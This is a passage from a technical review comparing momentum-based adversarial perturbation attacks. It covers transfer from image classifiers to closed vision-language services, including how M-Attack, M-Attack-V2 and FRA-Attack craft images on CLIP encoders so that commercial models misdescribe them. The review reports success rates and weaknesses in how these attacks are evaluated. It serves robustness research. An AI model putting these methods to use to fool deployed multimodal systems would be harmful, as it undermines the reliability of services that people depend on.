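*Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) tested targeted attacks from ResNet-50 to Inception v3 at five step counts from 10 to 400. After 400 steps, I-FGSM and its momentum version, MI-FGSM, each succeeded on 0.1% of images, compared with 1.5% for diverse inputs and 5.8% for Admix. Neither I-FGSM nor MI-FGSM exceeded 0.2% at any step count.

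Momentum slightly raised the success rate of targeted attacks that also searched for a flat maximum. After 400 steps with reverse adversarial perturbation, the rate was 0.1% for I-FGSM and 1.1% for MI-FGSM. When the search started later, the rates were 0.7% and 2.4%. These gains suggest that momentum can help a targeted attack once something else makes transfer possible.

The 2026 review runs targeted attacks for 300 steps and again uses ResNet-50 as the main surrogate. One of these attacks, IDAA, mixes local parts of the adversarial images and uses second-order momentum to adjust the step size in different regions. Its average success rate is 8.7%, compared with 10.8% for SU, which trains the perturbation on random crops as well as the whole image. These averages include the surrogate, on which SU succeeds every time and IDAA 34.3% of the time. Excluding the surrogate, IDAA averages 6.6%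 and SU 3.4%.

IDAA's weak result on its own surrogate suggests an optimisation problem as well as poor transfer. The benchmark doesn't include a version of IDAA without second-order momentum, so it can't show whether the momentum helps or hurts.

Success in untargeted attacks also doesn't reliably predict success in targeted ones. OPS, which averages over many random changes to the input, has the highest average untargeted success rate among the transformations, at 91.2%. L2T, which learns which transformations to combine at each step, averages 76.4%. For targeted attacks, L2T leads OPS by 56.6% to 37.7%. OPS still succeeds far more often than L2T against four of the five defences, including DiffPure, where the rates are 39.1% and 2.9%.

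Wang, Ge and colleagues write that transformations designed for targeted attacks generally beat those designed for untargeted ones, but their table doesn't clearly support this. Everywhere Attack, the best method designed for targeted attacks, averages 41.3%, well below L2T, which came from work on untargeted attacks.

### Ten steps, a hundred steps or equal time

Both benchmarks give every attack of a given type the same number of steps, but attacks don't all perform best with the same number. *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2024) varied the number of steps for seven attacks. VMI-FGSM kept improving with more steps, while several others improved only at first. Larger step sizes also helped several momentum attacks. A test with ten steps of size 1.6 may therefore rank attacks partly by how well those settings suit them.

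The best stopping point also depends on the target model. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (2021) ran MI-FGSM with random resizing and a gradient blur for up to 200 steps on Inception v3. On defended models, success rose and then fell. The momentum attack tested by Wang, Ren and colleagues also peaked before its last step.

Attacks that run for the same number of steps can also take different amounts of computing time. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) compared targeted attacks on DenseNet-201 first by steps and then by time. After 100 steps, MIDI-FGSM, which combines momentum with diverse inputs, was slightly behind a slower attack called SMI-FGSM. When both had 30 minutes per batch of images, MIDI-FGSM did better because it ran nearly twice as fast. With enough steps, MIDI-FGSM's success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80%, and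 it still took less time than 40 steps of Admix.

That rate is far above the 1.5% for diverse inputs on Inception v3. Suya and colleagues describe crafting perturbations on several local models, which may explain much of the gap, and they also attacked a different target. Their results show that a fixed step count can badly understate an attack's strength in one setting, but not that more steps would help as much elsewhere.

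An attacker who stops as soon as the surrogate models are fooled may stop too early. In the targeted test, the attack fooled all the surrogates almost immediately, but success on the target model kept rising. Running until the surrogates' loss levels off is also unreliable. Against an adversarially trained Inception v3, success peaked at around ten steps while the surrogates' loss kept increasing. Suya and colleagues recommend comparing attacks at equal running time, and leave a better stopping rule to future work.

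The number of gradients sampled per step can also favour some attacks. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* varied this number for VMI-FGSM, GRA, PGN and its own attack. All four improved markedly up to about 15 samples, and all except VMI-FGSM could still improve beyond that. Comparisons at five and 20 samples might therefore show different gaps between the attacks, even if every attack in each comparison used the same number.

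### Resizing, saved files and model weights

A deployed model may resize and crop a picture before classifying it, which can weaken a perturbation. Li and colleagues tested this with I-FGSM perturbations from ResNet-50. Including each target model's usual preprocessing raised average accuracy from 86.16% to 87.79%, so the attack success rate fell from 13.8% to 12.2%. Preprocessing could therefore change how attacks rank if one depends more on exact pixel positions than another.

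Saving the picture can have a similar effect. Wang, Ge and colleagues note that many studies test perturbations with fractional pixel values, whereas an ordinary image file stores whole numbers. They recommend saving each picture as a PNG or JPG before testing it. PNG preserves the rounded values, but JPG compression can change them again.

Two papers can attack "ResNet-50" with the same algorithm and report different success rates because they used different versions of the model's weights. According to the review, the widely used torchvision library has released new weights for its ResNet models, trained with stronger data augmentation, and the models with these weights are more robust.

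## Momentum in attacks on vision-language models

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and answers in text. Attackers can't compute gradients on the best-known ones, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, because the companies offer them only as services. They therefore craft the perturbation on open models and submit the altered picture to the service. Several such attacks from 2025 and 2026 use MI-FGSM or Adam, and three of the papers describing them also test a different optimiser. In those tests, MI-FGSM's success rate is between nine percentage points lower and thirty points higher than that of the same attack without momentum.

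### From labels to descriptions

A classifier has a fixed list of labels, and the attacker can write a loss for any of them. Descriptions have no such list. Attackers instead use an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a vector, called an embedding, so that pictures with similar content get similar vectors. The usual surrogates are versions of CLIP, a family of open encoders trained on pictures and their captions. The attacker chooses a second picture, the goal picture, which shows what the model should report seeing, and solves

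maximise cos(f(x′), f(x_goal)) over x′, subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

where f is the encoder and cos is the cosine similarity. The gradient of this similarity replaces ∇J, and the rest of MI-FGSM stays the same. An attacker could also match the picture to the embedding of a written description. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) considers both options and warns that similarity between pictures and text may be an unreliable objective.

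To measure success, researchers ask the service to describe both the attacked image and the target image. A language model then rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and the attack succeeds if the score exceeds a threshold.

### M-Attack and Patch Momentum

*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced M-Attack, which does not use momentum in its standard form. At each of 300 steps, it takes random crops of the attacked image and the target image, averages the similarity of their embeddings over three CLIP encoders, and makes an I-FGSM update. With a perturbation budget of 16 and a success threshold of 0.3, it succeeded on 95% of 100 images against GPT-4o, 78% against Gemini 2.0 and 29% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Matching whole images instead of crops made most attacks fail, so a good objective can evidently achieve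 a lot without momentum.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that successive gradients in M-Attack have a cosine similarity close to zero, even when the crops overlap heavily. The researchers attribute this partly to the use of vision transformers as surrogates. These models divide their input into a fixed grid of patches, so a small shift of the crop changes the content of every patch.

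Their successor, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients of ten crops per step, adds two images similar to the target image as extra targets, and uses four CLIP encoders. It also replaces the plain sign step with Patch Momentum, which is Adam with decay factors of 0.9 and 0.99, a step size of 1.275, and no sign function to cancel the effect of the second moment. Zhao and colleagues add the interpretation that averaging over steps also averages over more crops without extra computation, because each past gradient came from different crops.

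With ten crops per step, the similarity between successive gradients rises to about 0.2. If each gradient is a fixed shared direction plus independent noise, its similarity to the shared direction is √0.2, or about 0.45. On this rough estimate, momentum's running average, with a decay factor of 0.9, eventually cuts the noise variance by a factor of 19 and raises the similarity to about 0.91. But the perturbation is itself a sum of 300 steps, so much of the noise may cancel even without momentum.

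### Swapping the optimiser

A third attack, FRA-Attack, uses MI-FGSM by default. It comes from *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) and builds on the method in *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which matches the features of individual patches as well as the embedding of the whole picture. FRA-Attack concentrates on fine detail in the patch features. It also weakens the high-frequency part of each gradient, much as a blur would, before adding it to the accumulated gradient. It uses the same three CLIP encoders as M-Attack, a budget of 16, 300 steps and μ = 1, but a stricter success threshold of 0.5.

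All three papers tried other optimisers within the same attack. The "plain" column below gives results for sign steps without momentum:

| Attack | Target model | Plain | MI-FGSM | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | GPT-4o | 95% | 93% | 95% |
| M-Attack | Gemini 2.0 | 78% | 91% | 86% |
| M-Attack | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 20% | 28% |
| M-Attack-V2 | GPT-4o | 98% | 96% | 99% |
| M-Attack-V2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% | 87% | 97% |
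| M-Attack-V2 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46% | 57% | 67% |
| FRA-Attack | GPT-5.4 | 33% | 43% | 45% |
| FRA-Attack | Claude Opus 4.6 | 56% | 82% | 74% |
| FRA-Attack | Gemini 3 Flash | 25% | 55% | 51% |

MI-FGSM beats plain steps in five rows and loses in four. Each rate seems to be based on about 100 images, so many of these differences could be due to chance. If the rates are independent, only three of the differences exceed two standard errors. All three favor MI-FGSM, and they occur with M-Attack on Gemini 2.0 and with FRA-Attack on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

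The nine-point loss on Claude 3.5 Sonnet may partly come from a difference in step size. The plain attack reached 29% with steps of 0.75, while the settings listed by Li, Zhao and colleagues imply steps of 1 for the momentum version. With steps of 1, the plain attack reached 26%, which would reduce the loss to six points.

FRA-Attack provides the best evidence for momentum. MI-FGSM raised its average success over the three models from 38% to 60%. In a separate test on 1,000 pictures, removing the gradient filter lowered the average by 2.4 points, and removing the fine-detail matching lowered it by 3.8. Momentum, which Yuan and colleagues took from earlier work, seems to matter much more than either of their own additions. The number of surrogate encoders matters even more, since using one instead of three reduced the average from 57% to 14%.

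It isn't clear why momentum helps FRA-Attack so much more than the other two. One reason may be that M-Attack and M-Attack-V2 already fool GPT-4o almost every time at a threshold of 0.3, which leaves little room to improve. Li, Zhao and colleagues also used a stricter measure, counting how often a description matched at least half of the keywords that people had assigned to the target image. By this measure, momentum raised M-Attack's rate from 54% to 62% on GPT-4o and from 53% to 66% on Gemini 2.0, so a high success rate can hide some of momentum's benefit. That doesn't explain the results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the rate was 13% with momentum, 18% with plain steps of 0.75 and 12% with plain steps of 1.

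Longer perturbations could also explain some of the gains. In M-Attack, the root mean square change per pixel value was about 9.2 with plain steps, 11.7 with MI-FGSM and 9.9 with Adam, out of a possible 16. So momentum's 13-point gain on Gemini 2.0 came with a perturbation more than a quarter longer than with plain steps. The other two papers don't report perturbation lengths for their optimiser tests.

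Adam is the safest choice in these tests, as it never trails plain steps by more than a point. It beats MI-FGSM in six of the nine rows. Its advantage is clearest in M-Attack-V2, where it also raised the share of GPT-4o descriptions that matched every keyword to 40%, from 23% with MI-FGSM and 19% with plain steps. The second moment may not explain Adam's advantage, because Adam also keeps gradient magnitudes and discounts old gradients faster than MI-FGSM does with μ = 1. Under the assumptions of the calculation above, Adam's typical step in M-Attack-V2 would be only about half the nominal 1.275, because the gradients are so inconsistent.

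### Removing Patch Momentum on newer models

Zhao and colleagues also tested their attack on models from 2026, with 300 steps, a budget of 16 and a threshold of 0.3. GPT-6.1 Sol rated the descriptions, including its own.

| Target model | M-Attack, 100 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 100 pairs | M-Attack, 1,000 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 28% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 26% | 52% |
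| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% | 32% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | – | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% | 72% | 88% |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% | 87% | 97% |

M-Attack-V2 is clearly stronger than M-Attack, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of momentum because M-Attack-V2 also processes ten times as many crops per step. Zhao and colleagues report that 100 steps of M-Attack-V2 beat 500 steps of M-Attack, but M-Attack-V2 still processed 1,000 crops in that comparison, twice as many as M-Attack.

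An ablation removed one component at a time. Without Patch Momentum, the attack's success rate fell from 58% to 46% on GPT-6 Luna but rose from 68% to 70% on GPT-6 Astra. Keeping momentum but using one crop per step instead of ten reduced the rates to 44% and 57%. Averaging over crops within each step therefore helped on both models, but momentum, which averages over steps, helped only on GPT-6 Luna.

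Even the 12-point effect on Luna is uncertain, because the full attack's success rate there varied by 18 points across tests with the same nominal settings. It was 58% in this test, 72% in another and 76% in the main comparison. On Astra it ranged from 60% to 69%. Some of this spread may come from the services' default sampling, which lets a model describe the same picture differently each time. Asking for several descriptions of each picture, both with and without momentum in the attack, would give a more reliable estimate.

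Another experiment varied the momentum coefficient from 0.2 to 1.2. Success rates on Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol stayed between 58% and 71%, even though a coefficient of 0.2 leaves almost no memory of past gradients. In the printed update, a coefficient above 1 would give the new gradient a negative weight, so this experiment presumably used a different formula. The results still suggest that M-Attack-V2 doesn't depend much on long memory when it averages ten crops per step.

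### Judges, thresholds and model versions

The success rates depend heavily on the threshold. Li, Zhao and colleagues instructed the judge to give scores of 0.3 to 0.5 to descriptions that share a general theme but differ in content, so a threshold of 0.3 counts some loose matches as successes. In their test on 1,000 pictures, M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o was 86.8% at a threshold of 0.3 and 23.4% at 0.8. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports a similar 22.4% at 0.8, but only 2.1% on GPT-5.4.

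A loose threshold can also make a failed attack look successful. Yuan and colleagues tested four older attacks on six open models. At a threshold of 0.3, three of the attacks (AttackVLM, AdvDiffVLM and SSA-CWA) succeeded at most 11% of the time on five of the models but between 54% and 68% on the sixth, Gemma 3 27B. At 0.5, their success rates on Gemma fell to between 11% and 16%. Gemma may have produced vague descriptions that resembled many pictures. Scoring its descriptions of the unattacked pictures in the same way would test this.

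Each result also applies only to the model version tested, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. They report a 98% success rate for M-Attack on GPT-5, while Yuan and colleagues report 55.4% on GPT-5.4. Both tests used the same threshold and GPT-4o as the judge. They used different target images, but this is unlikely to explain the whole drop. But newer models aren't always harder to fool. M-Attack's success rate on Claude rose from 29% on 3.5 Sonnet to 85% on Sonnet 5.5, although the judge also changed.

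A provider can also change how it processes pictures before the model receives them. In tests on GPT-4o by Zhao and colleagues, M-Attack-V2 still succeeded 97% of the time after JPEG compression, but the rate fell to 7% when they cleaned the pictures with a diffusion model at a strong setting.
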